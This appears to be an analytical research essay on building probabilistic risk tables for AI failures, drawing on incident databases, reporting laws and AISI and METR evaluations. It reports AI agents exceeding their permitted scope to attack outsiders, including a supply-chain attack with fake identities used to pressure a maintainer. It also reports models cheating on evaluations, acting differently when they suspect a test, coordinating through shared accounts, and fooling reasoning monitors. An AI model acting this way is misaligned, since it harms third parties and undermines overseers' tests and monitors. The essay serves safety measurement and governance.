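Some measures have changed more gradually. An earlier AISI report, described in Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, found that models succeeded at apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from under 10% two years before. That is at least a fivefold increase, or a $g$ of about 0.8. With nine recorded successes a year, the best period would be about eight months. The same report found that AISI's testers needed several hours to find a general way around a model's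 safety rules, up from minutes. More capable models and stronger safeguards push the risk in opposite directions, so neither trend alone shows how the rate of harm has changed.

**The same model can fail at different rates under different conditions.** AISI switched off GPT-6 Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters designed to block attacks, so 29.2% is not an estimate for the public product. When AISI rewrote the instructions to clarify what was in scope, the model still completed attacks on simulated internet targets, but only occasionally. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A different reply might have produced a different rate. AISI considered the main limitation of its results to be that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

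Zero Energy had similar complications. A network error gave the models an easier starting position than AISI intended, and no human defenders were watching. But AISI noted that better software around the model, a larger budget or a person guiding it could improve the results. A company can therefore make an old measurement invalid without changing the model, by adding a search tool or changing a filter. The measurement can also become invalid when new users ask for different things or attackers learn from each other.

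Frequent testing can make up for some of this. A diesel starts about 18 times a year, but testers can run many copies of a model at once. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy took about 15 hours and cost $168, so a hundred would cost roughly $17,000. If a new model can be tested that cheaply, there is little reason to estimate its rate from an old one. The exception is harm in real use, because testers have to wait for those failures to occur. At nine real failures a year, a model that stayed current for only two months would have one or two before it was replaced.

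### What might carry over to the next model

**Failure categories** are the most likely to stay valid. The ways a pump can fail have hardly changed since the 1970s, although its failure rates have. AISI likewise concluded that information from earlier incidents helps testers assess a new model. Testers can use a list of past failures to decide where to look, even if they can learn little from it about how often they will find something.

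But a list based on old models can miss new behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission before attacking, so no one could have learned from their records that a newer model would misread an automated reply. AISI called detecting failures that earlier models had not shown "an urgent and open technical question".

**Variation between models** can provide a prior for the next model, as variation between plants does for reactors. Assuming 48 runs each, the three models' attack rates have a mean of 12%. Subtracting the variance expected from chance, as OREDA's estimator does, gives a prior of roughly Beta(0.46, 3.4). This prior carries about as much weight as four runs, and its 90% range is 0.03% to 44%. The wide range reflects how little can be learned from three models, and a few dozen tests of the new model would outweigh the prior.

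Even this prior assumes the models are like plants drawn from one population. But the models are successive products of one company, and their rates rose with each version. An analyst who expected the rise to continue would put the next model's rate well above 12%.

Trends are a weaker basis for prediction. The odds of an attack rose about sixfold from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, and another sixfold rise would put the next model's attack rate at about 72%. But developers who know about a failure can train the next model to avoid it, and a successful fix could bring the rate close to zero. A trend in general ability seems more likely to continue, because developers are trying to increase that ability. When they are trying to remove a failure, the last change in its rate is a poor guide even to whether the rate will next rise or fall.

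## What AI incident records and evaluations count today

In late 2026, hardly any public source on AI reports both the number of failures and the exposure. AI incident collections, which rely mainly on the news, record failures but not exposure. Evaluations provide exposure, because testers know how many times they ran the model, but test conditions may differ a lot from ordinary use.

### Public collections of incidents

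Editors of the AI Incident Database write up harmful events from news stories, court filings and official notices. In mid-November 2026, the highest entry number on the database's home page was 1,828. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) had put the total at more than 750.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They need at least one source that supports the essential facts, but they do not rule on whether the allegations are true.

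Each entry normally covers one event, however many articles describe it, and an event can be almost any size. Entry 1,824 covers a romance scam ring in Taiwan that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Entry 1,825 covers a self-driving bus in Japan that hit a stone wall without injuring anyone. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how much harm occurred.

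Incidents also count when the AI system works as designed, as in a scam that uses a faked video. An early version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses language models to classify the database's entries, tagged 51% of them as intentional. A PRA would have to model intentional incidents separately from accidental failures, because the frequency of fraud, for example, depends on how many people want to commit it.

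The rule for near harm leaves out some events that a reactor analyst would want. Editors count a near harm when a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not when the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. In the second case a safeguard worked on demand, and analysts need to count those successes to calculate how often the safeguard fails.

Editors normally exclude errors that stay inside a test, but some tests have affected outsiders. In late October 2026, AI agents run by a safety-testing firm, Trajectory Labs, attempted exploits on the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated staff. Epoch reported three events, which became a single entry. It did not name the models because it had not verified which were involved, so an analyst can't attribute the events to a particular model.

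The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a collection about ten times as large, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which listed about 18,935 entries in November 2026. These include hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not yet done so. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, software takes about 1,000 AI-related events a day from a news service, and language models identify the incidents and hazards among them. The OECD does not verify the articles. It gives the number identified per day as about 10 in one place and an average of 30 in another.

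Some of the difference in size comes from looser coding. These entries are from 9 and 10 November 2026, and the last column is a judgement based on Atherton and McGregor's rules:

| Event | OECD label | Probable treatment in the AI Incident Database |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An official predicts that AI may cost Germany 800,000 jobs over 15 years | Hazard | Excluded as a forecast |
| Norway restricts new data centres to protect its electricity supply | Hazard | Excluded, because no harmful event has happened |
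| Australia announces an AI regulator after an OpenAI agent's breach in June | Incident | Added to the entry for the breach |

The last row may also be a double count. The OECD's software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, collects reports directly from companies through its AI Incident Sharing initiative, which it launched with more than 15 companies to cover both attacks and accidents (MITRE, 2024). MITRE says that trusted contributors send and receive anonymised records in a standard format that security teams already use. This could capture events that never reach the news. MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. These techniques are closer to failure modes than to incident counts. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows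 through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report more than 20 new case studies and more than 45 new techniques, but do not say how many incidents companies have shared.

### Why news reports do not give a rate

The number of entries in a news-based collection depends on four quantities:

entries = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms reported × share of reports that editors find and accept

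A risk analyst wants to know the second of these four quantities but can observe only their product, the number of entries. If that number doubles, any of the four may have doubled.

The AI Incident Database shows how much editors' searches can affect incident counts. Its editors added 109 entries from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns against reading clusters in the second batch as a measure of how often harm occurs. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of faked election videos there and searched the local press for earlier cases. The search filled gaps in the record but also made Kosovo look unusually dangerous.

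Dates cause a similar problem because editors often add an event long after it happened. One entry in the same batch, for example, has an incident date of 2020. The rise from 109 to 148 therefore does not show that more incidents occurred between May and July.

The OECD plots AI incidents and hazards as a share of all AI news events, and reports that this share has fallen. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and likewise tracks each theme's share of coverage. But news coverage is a poor substitute for use as a denominator. Suppose that in one year incidents rise by 50% and AI news doubles, so that incidents fall by 25% as a share of news. If use of AI grows fivefold in that year, incidents per use fall by 70%, but if use grows by only 20%, incidents per use rise by 25%.

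Reactor analysts could estimate missing demand counts from test schedules. A chatbot's developer has its usage logs, but an outsider has no comparable way to estimate how many times people asked it for medical advice, for example.

### What developers have to report

Legal duties could produce more complete counts than the news does. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the National Law Review, these include:

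- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or a loss of control over the model, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert safety controls.

A California State Assembly analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Because these thresholds are so high, there may be very few reports. A year without any would be consistent with a wide range of incident frequencies, much like the record of large pipe breaks. The main exception to the high thresholds is deception, which can be reportable even when nobody has been hurt.

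A report must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. Counsel Stack's copy of the law does not require the report to state how much the model had been used. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the state will publish anonymised, aggregated information each year from 2027. If it publishes only totals, outsiders won't be able to tell whether five incidents involved one model or five.

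Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries might contain more information about exposure, but they are confidential.

Other American rules cover different events:

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
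| Federal securities rules | Cybersecurity incidents that matter to a public company's investors | Four business days |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (a bill) | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents | Seven days after discovery |

The second row comes from CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, which found no general federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour as of September 2026. The third row comes from the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The bill it describes would cover attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, so it would produce more reports than SB 53, including some about behaviour that had not harmed anyone.

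In October, a White House task force called incident reporting a duty rather than a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios story, says the report did not specify how the government would monitor compliance or what penalties might apply.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and a voluntary code of practice describes how they can comply. New York has also passed a reporting requirement, in the RAISE Act. Both laws, like California's, require a report when something goes wrong, so even full compliance would supply only the number of incidents, which is the numerator of a failure rate.

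When a reporting deadline starts at discovery, the timing of reports also depends on how quickly the developer notices the incident. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to data from Services Australia, a government agency, and to three other systems. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a Guardian story, says OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in mid-September. Anyone counting incidents in July would have missed it. A 15-day limit would probably have shortened the delay between discovery and reporting, but not the delay before discovery.

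### What developers disclose themselves

Developers also describe failures voluntarily, in incident reports and in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. They can observe failures and use better than anyone else, but they choose what to disclose.

Anthropic told the US State Department that one of its test models had submitted 19 visa applications through a public web form in August 2026 and one in May. An analyst could count this as 20 unauthorised actions, two episodes or one faulty model. Each count needs a different denominator, such as forms the model had a chance to submit, test runs or models. UA.News reports that Anthropic's published account did not name the systems involved, so someone who read only that account might not realise that it covered the same events as the State Department's.

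The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, lets its members privately share information about threats and vulnerabilities. A warning from one member can help another fix a weakness even without a failure rate. To calculate failure rates as OREDA does, members would also have to share records of use in which nothing went wrong.

### One test with three results

The non-profit METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to measure its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR used over 100 tasks, lasting from a few minutes to a day.

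The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The estimate depends on how METR scores these attempts:

| Scoring of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
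| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same attempts by the same model. The interval in the first row spans a factor of eight, so an analyst who saw only that row would underestimate the uncertainty. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

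An invented example shows how the scoring of cheating affects a model's measured time horizon. A model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three and fails three without cheating, and it cheats on the other four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles, the time horizon is about 7, 16 or 37 hours, respectively. If success declined more slowly with task length, the three time horizons would be further apart.

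Discarding the attempts removes more data from some tasks than from others. It would have left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the upper limit in the second row is more than five years of full-time work.

The best scoring rule depends on what the analyst wants to know. Cheating is poor evidence that a model can do a long programming job honestly, but for a PRA of agents breaking out of their permitted limits, the cheating attempts are the failures to count and the number of runs is the exposure. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model it had tested with the same basic software, but its summary does not give the rate. Any cheating that METR missed would count as honest success under all three rules.

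METR says the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. So even a well-measured rate may not apply to ordinary use, where people ask for different things. Suppose half the tasks in a test tempt the model to break a rule, and it breaks the rule in 10% of those tasks and in 0.01% of ordinary ones. Its overall rate in the test is about 5%. If only one real task in a thousand is tempting, its rate in use is about 0.02%, or 250 times lower. An analyst could make this correction with the developer's usage data if the model behaved the same way in both settings. That is doubtful for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR observed reasoning about its test environment.

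OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI also told METR about incidents from its internal use of the model, which outsiders could not have counted. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared them, but said it might become more worried if future models showed far less bad behaviour, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. A falling incident count would then be as hard to interpret as the fall in reported diesel failures.

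### Where AI risk models get their numbers

Researchers have begun to build quantitative risk models for AI despite these gaps. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) provides a method but no table of failure rates. Assessors use a workbook to search for hazards, trace the steps from each hazard to harm, and record their reasoning and uncertainty. Two teams could follow this method and still reach different estimates, as teams using the same human reliability method sometimes do.

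SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has gone further with numbers. Its general approach is in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies it to cyberattacks. The cyber models combine three kinds of evidence:

| Part of the model | Source of the numbers |
| --- | --- |
| Risk without AI | Data gathered for a baseline |
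| Ability of current AI models | Scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench |
| Effect of that ability on each step of an attack | Estimates by human experts and language models |

The software then links the estimates in a network of probabilities and draws random values to calculate the range of possible harm, much as a reactor PRA does.

This design estimates the effect of AI from benchmark scores and judgement instead of a count of AI-assisted attacks. An earlier paper, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), also relies on experts to turn benchmark results into risk estimates. The pipe-break panel had a similar task when it judged how often cracks become breaks, but it had decades of crack and leak records to work from.

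Small differences in expert judgement can produce large differences in estimated harm. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year without AI, 5% succeed, and each success costs $100,000, for a total of $5 million. One expert thinks AI will raise the number of attempts by 50% and the success rate to 8%, for a total of $12 million. Another expects 20% more attempts and a success rate of 6%, for a total of $7.2 million. Their predicted success rates differ by only two percentage points, but the first expert attributes $7 million of extra harm to AI and the second $2.2 million.

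Language models make it easy to estimate many parameters, and SaferAI compared their estimates with those of human experts. Close agreement would be only weak evidence of accuracy, because the models have probably learned from much of the same published material that the experts have read.

Benchmark errors also carry over into expert estimates. If a model scores high by finding the answer key, an expert who takes the score at face value will overestimate the model's ability to carry out the kind of attack the benchmark tests. The expert might still be right to worry about a model that breaks into its own test, but would need a different parameter for that risk.

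## What a shared table of AI failure parameters would have to specify

In July 2026, the British testing institute AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with AI agents. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* gives both figures, so we can try to build one row of an AI failure table from them.

The agents had to break into a simulated network, and AISI had given them internet access to download tools. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into approving the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

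Ten runs in 122 give a Jeffreys estimate of Beta(10.5, 112.5), with a mean of 8.5% and a 90% range of 4.8% to 13%. The result has the same form as a row in the NRC's table, but it would mislead almost anyone who used it.

### Seven models in one row

AISI had tested seven models. The count for the first model below follows by subtraction, and the estimates use a Jeffreys prior:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Estimate | 90% range |
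| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 22% | 12% to 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 4.2% | 0.5% to 11% |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 1.1% | 0.004% to 4.2% |

If all seven models were equally likely to take unauthorised action, the chance that Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of the ten runs that included it would be about 1 in 3,000. The pooled figure of 8.2% therefore depends heavily on how many times AISI ran each model. If AISI had run each model equally often and the observed rates had stayed the same, the figure would have been 3.4%.

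### What the boundary has to include

In AISI's tests, the developers' cyber classifiers were off, and nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its scope. An AI component boundary therefore has to cover the model, its tools, its safeguards and the operator's instructions.

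Safeguards could change the rate a great deal. Anthropic studied three incidents from its own tests in depth and found that the cyber classifiers on one of its products would have blocked all three. But with only three cases, the 95th percentile for the chance of missing an attack is still about 44%, so an analyst could not enter a rate of zero for the version with safeguards.

Later tests show how much the rest of the set-up matters. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's follow-up, which used 100 simulated scenarios. A newer model, Mythos 5.1, tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 0.3% of runs. In Anthropic's simulations of such incidents, the same model took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time. Those simulations included a task that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and the two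 organisations did not count exactly the same behaviour.

Test reports and system cards already describe much of this set-up, but there is no standard list of details that would let an analyst tell whether two results belong in the same row.

### Which actions count, and per what

AISI's follow-up divides an attack into five stages, from investigating an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code. The first two stages have no effect outside the task, much like the incipient faults in maintenance records. All eight models often investigated outsiders, so a table that counted every stage would make them look more alike than they are. The stages are a good basis for failure modes and severity classes, but other testers would have to adopt them.

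The unit of exposure changes the figure even more. The message count here comes from a security company's account, NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*:

| Failures | Exposure | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 runs | 122 runs | 0.082 per run |
| 19 actions | 122 runs | 0.16 per run |
| 19 actions | Over 212,000 messages | About 0.00009 per message |

Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they were not independent events. If Mythos 5's 17 actions had been independent, we would expect them to be spread over about 14 of its runs instead of nine. Runs are therefore the better unit for estimating how often trouble starts, while actions are more useful for estimating how much trouble follows.

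Runs also vary in length. The seven runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. If an agent has a 10% chance of misbehaving in 10 hours and the hourly rate is constant, it has a 30% chance in 34 hours. A table would need to list agent-hours as well as runs, and developers could get both from their logs.

The exposure should count only runs in which the failure was possible. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, involving six runs. It later found a seventh run in transcripts that the first search had missed, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The rate is about one in 23,500 using the six runs from the first search, and about one in 69 million using all seven runs and the wider search. The wider search was useful for finding failures, but many of the extra transcripts probably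 came from work in which the model had no opportunity to attack anyone.

### Who decides what happened

Anthropic initially described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly stated that they were in a simulation. After further analysis, the company concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and that some of their behaviour was reckless. If a table had separate rows for faulty test environments and misaligned models, its maintainers would have had to move these events from the first row to the second.

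A coder cannot settle such cases by asking the model. Järviniemi and colleagues edited Mythos 5's record of its earlier work to make clear that the maintainer was a real person. When asked separately, the model then usually stated that an attack would harm someone, but it continued the attack in every sample. When they also added an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

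Nuclear power already has independent coders at Idaho National Laboratory. *Common Cause Failure Data and Alpha Factor Modeling* (Schroeder, 2015) explains that they also look for possible common-cause failures. For AI, the closest equivalent is METR, which has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents and is also due to review AISI's. These reviews cover only a few incidents, while a shared table would need coders who had access to every developer's records and used the same rules for all of them.

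### Versions and the spread between them

The final-stage results from AISI's follow-up, grouped here by model family with the oldest version first, show why each row needs a version:

| Family | Version | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos | 5 | 60% |
| Mythos | 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Opus | 4.8 | 8% |
| Opus | 5 | 1% |
| Opus | 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT | 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT | 5.6 Sol | 7% |
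| GPT | 6 Astra | 32% |

Mythos 5 and its successor differ by a factor of 200. Because models are replaced so quickly, a row should expire when the developer changes the model, its tools or its safeguards, or on a fixed date if none of these changes. Developers already give their models version names, but somebody would have to withdraw the old rows.

The table should also report the variation between systems. Idaho National Laboratory's study of diesel generators, for example, shows how reliability differs by manufacturer and rating. Matching a beta distribution to the mean and variance of the eight rates above gives roughly Beta(0.2, 1.3). As a prior for a new model, this distribution would count for only about as much as one and a half runs.

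With these requirements, the July test gives a much narrower row:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| System | Mythos 5 with internet access, cyber classifiers off, and no instruction against using the internet or deceiving people |
| Failure | At least one unauthorised action against real people or organisations during a run |
| Worst severity | Attempted supply-chain attack, no harm found |
| Failures and exposure | 9 in 43 runs |
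| Distribution | Beta(9.5, 34.5) |
| Possible shared causes | Faulty prompts, and accounts passed from one agent to another |
| Coding | AISI, with an outside review planned |
| Validity | This version and set-up only |

### Failures with a shared cause

The entry on shared causes is a reason to doubt the beta distribution, which assumes that runs are independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. Some runs may therefore have gone wrong only because an earlier one had, so the real uncertainty is wider than 12% to 32%.

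Reactor analysts keep separate tables for failures that share a cause, called common-cause failures (CCF). Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* lists them with their own priors and component boundaries. Many of these tables use alpha factors. For a pair of components, α₂ is the fraction of failure events in which both fail from a shared cause.

Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, give the figures for diesel generators failing to start. The prior for α₂ is Beta(0.469, 22.4), with a mean of 0.02. Between 2006 and 2020 there were 153.4 independent failures (analysts can count a partial failure as less than one) and one common-cause event. The update is the usual addition:

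Beta(0.469 + 1, 22.4 + 153.4) = Beta(1.469, 175.8), with a mean of 0.0083.

In 1,000 failure events, about 992 would involve one diesel and 8 would involve both. Of the 1,008 failed diesels, 16 (1.6%) would have failed in shared events. If each diesel fails to start with probability 0.0022, the probability of losing both to a shared cause is about 0.000036, compared with 0.000005 for two independent failures. The shared cause is about seven times as likely, although the estimate rests on a single event and a prior.

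This calculation assumes that staff test both diesels together. If they test them at different times, a second formula gives about half the result. *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, by Stott, Britton and colleagues, examines the effects of using the nuclear factors for aerospace systems when the models have these testing assumptions built in. Using the factors for AI would be even harder to justify.

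AI analysts could borrow the method, starting with its rules for grouping components. The NRC notes in its guidance that components from different manufacturers may share a design. Similarly, two companies may sell assistants built on the same model, so a customer who uses one to check the other may have less protection than it appears.

A monitor can also fail because of the behaviour it is meant to catch. Anthropic found that its new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Suppose an agent attacks in 1% of runs and a monitor misses 2% of ordinary attacks. Multiplying the two rates gives one missed attack in 5,000 runs. But if a quarter of attacks come with reasoning that always fools the monitor, the rate is about one in 380. An AI table would need a separate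 row for joint failures of the agent and monitor.

### A million sessions with one model

Copies of a model have the same trained weights, so they are more alike than two diesel generators are. A large number of sessions is therefore good evidence about that model. If a million sessions representative of its use included no failures, the Jeffreys estimate of its failure rate would have a 95th percentile of about two failures per million sessions.

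They say much less about other models. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two sessions with the same model, when models differ in their failure rates. Then $n$ sessions with one model tell us as much about the average model as

$n_{\text{eff}} = \dfrac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$

sessions that each use a different model. If the rates follow a beta distribution, ρ is 1/(a + b + 1), which is about 0.4 for the Beta(0.2, 1.3) above. A million sessions are then worth about 2.5. Ten models with a million sessions each would be worth about 25, and even that assumes the models are independent, although several may come from one developer and share training methods.

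Repeated tests of one model can overlap in a similar way. A rate of 0.3% implies at least 286 runs, so AISI must have used some of its 100 scenarios more than once with Mythos 5.1. Those runs are good evidence about the scenarios AISI chose, but they are not independent samples of the situations that might arise in use.

### Who would keep the table

Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents on 30 July 2026. Five days later, AISI and another testing organisation both reported further cases, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Nobody combined the three sets of results into one count. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) lists what AI incident reporting lacks, including standard definitions, reporting formats and incentives to disclose.

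Several proposals for AI incident reporting draw on practices in nuclear power and aviation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews this literature, including work by Ortega on how those industries report and investigate accidents and near misses. The proposals differ in who would receive the reports and how much protection reporters would have.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) favours a government agency. It notes that the NRC and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, both require reports of some events that harmed nobody. Under its proposal, what counts as an incident would depend on a developer's safety claims, so a developer could reduce its incident count by claiming less. The paper suggests the agency could review those claims before a model's release. A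 fixed list of failure modes would be a simpler way to avoid the problem.

*Beyond Training* (2026) discusses Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the European Union should separate AI incident reporting from liability and set up independent investigators, as aviation does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how NASA acts as a neutral host, collecting confidential safety reports for the American aviation regulator so that people do not have to report their mistakes directly to the body that could punish them. American aviation also offers limited immunity to encourage voluntary reports.

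Confidential reports help investigators learn what went wrong, but they do not provide a failure rate. If two developers each have 100 near misses in a million sessions, and one reports 80 while the other reports 20, the less candid developer will look four times as safe. Compulsory reporting reduces this problem only if someone can check the records, and a developer can miss an incident even when looking for one, as Anthropic's first search shows.

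An industry body would probably get franker reports than a regulator, as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations seems to. But it would also have an interest in making its members look safe, and outsiders could not check its counts. It seems best for a regulator to require developers to report serious incidents and exposure, and for a neutral host to code the records and collect confidential reports of near misses.

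Confidentiality is harder to maintain for AI than for reactors. The NRC's averages cover about a hundred plants, which conceals each plant's record, but a useful row in an AI table has to name the model, and that identifies the developer. Pooling data anonymously, as OREDA does, would therefore not work. Testers could still publish named results from standard tests, as AISI did for eight models from two developers, while the table's host restricted access to records of real use.

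AISI and Anthropic have already used tiered access on a small scale. A few researchers at both organisations could read the full transcripts of AISI's incident, and a larger group could read redacted versions. The host should also keep some test scenarios secret, since a developer could otherwise train its next model to pass them.

### Objections to such a table

Deliberate misuse may have no natural failure rate. This is a serious problem for some rows of the table, though not for the July test, where nobody asked the agents to attack outsiders. If a safeguard fails in 1% of independent attempts, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. The attacker can then reuse or share the method that worked, and the 1% no longer applies. Testers can measure how a safeguard performs against a fixed set of attacks, or how long a skilled person takes to get around it.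 Experts would still have to estimate how many people will try and how quickly they will adapt.

Models that recognise a test can distort measured failure rates, even for accidental failures. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in only 2% of the follow-up runs. Newer Anthropic models did so much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether they attacked less because they behaved better or because they recognised the test. Recognising a test can also raise the rate. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, so it may have attacked more readily than it would on the real internet.

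One remedy is to report failure rates separately for runs with and without signs that the model suspected a test. Suppose a model suspects a test in 80% of runs and never attacks in those, but attacks in 5% of the others. Its overall rate is 1%, but the 5% may be a better guide to real use. However, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the scenarios that don't raise suspicion may differ in other ways. Analysts would have to check the test results against monitored real use, as the NRC did when it compared pump tests with unplanned demands.

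**AI catastrophes** have no count, so experts would have to estimate their rate from precursors, as they do for large pipe breaks. Some precursors already exist. In Anthropic's most serious incident, 15 real systems installed a malicious package that Mythos 5 had published.

It is hard to estimate how often a precursor would lead to disaster. In AISI's most serious case, a human reviewer stopped the attack. The reviewer's one success in one attempt gives a 90% range of 0.2% to 77% for the chance that such a reviewer fails. More incidents would narrow that range, but they would not show how often a successful attack would cause a catastrophe.

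The replies to these objections work for some parameters but not others:

| Testers or developers could count soon | Experts would still have to judge |
| --- | --- |
| Unauthorised actions per run in a standard test | The chance that such an action causes a catastrophe |
| Known attacks that a monitor misses | How well it would detect a new kind of attack |
| Successes against a safeguard in a fixed set of attempts | How often attackers will try, and how they will adapt |
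| Detected failures per session in real use | How many failures went undetected |
| Differences between current models | The rate for a new model before anyone has tested it |

The entries on the left still need the boundaries and coding rules described above, and those on real use also need the developers' cooperation.

Readers could also trust a published average more than the evidence justifies. Analysts repeated the 0.03 figure for diesel start failures in one table after another, and "AI agents attack outsiders in 8.5% of runs" would be even easier to repeat. Printing a range and an expiry date beside the number would help careful readers, but others would quote the number alone. The table's publisher could make this less likely by giving results only for named versions and set-ups, with no average across models. An analyst who needed a prior for a new model could use the published variation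 between models instead.
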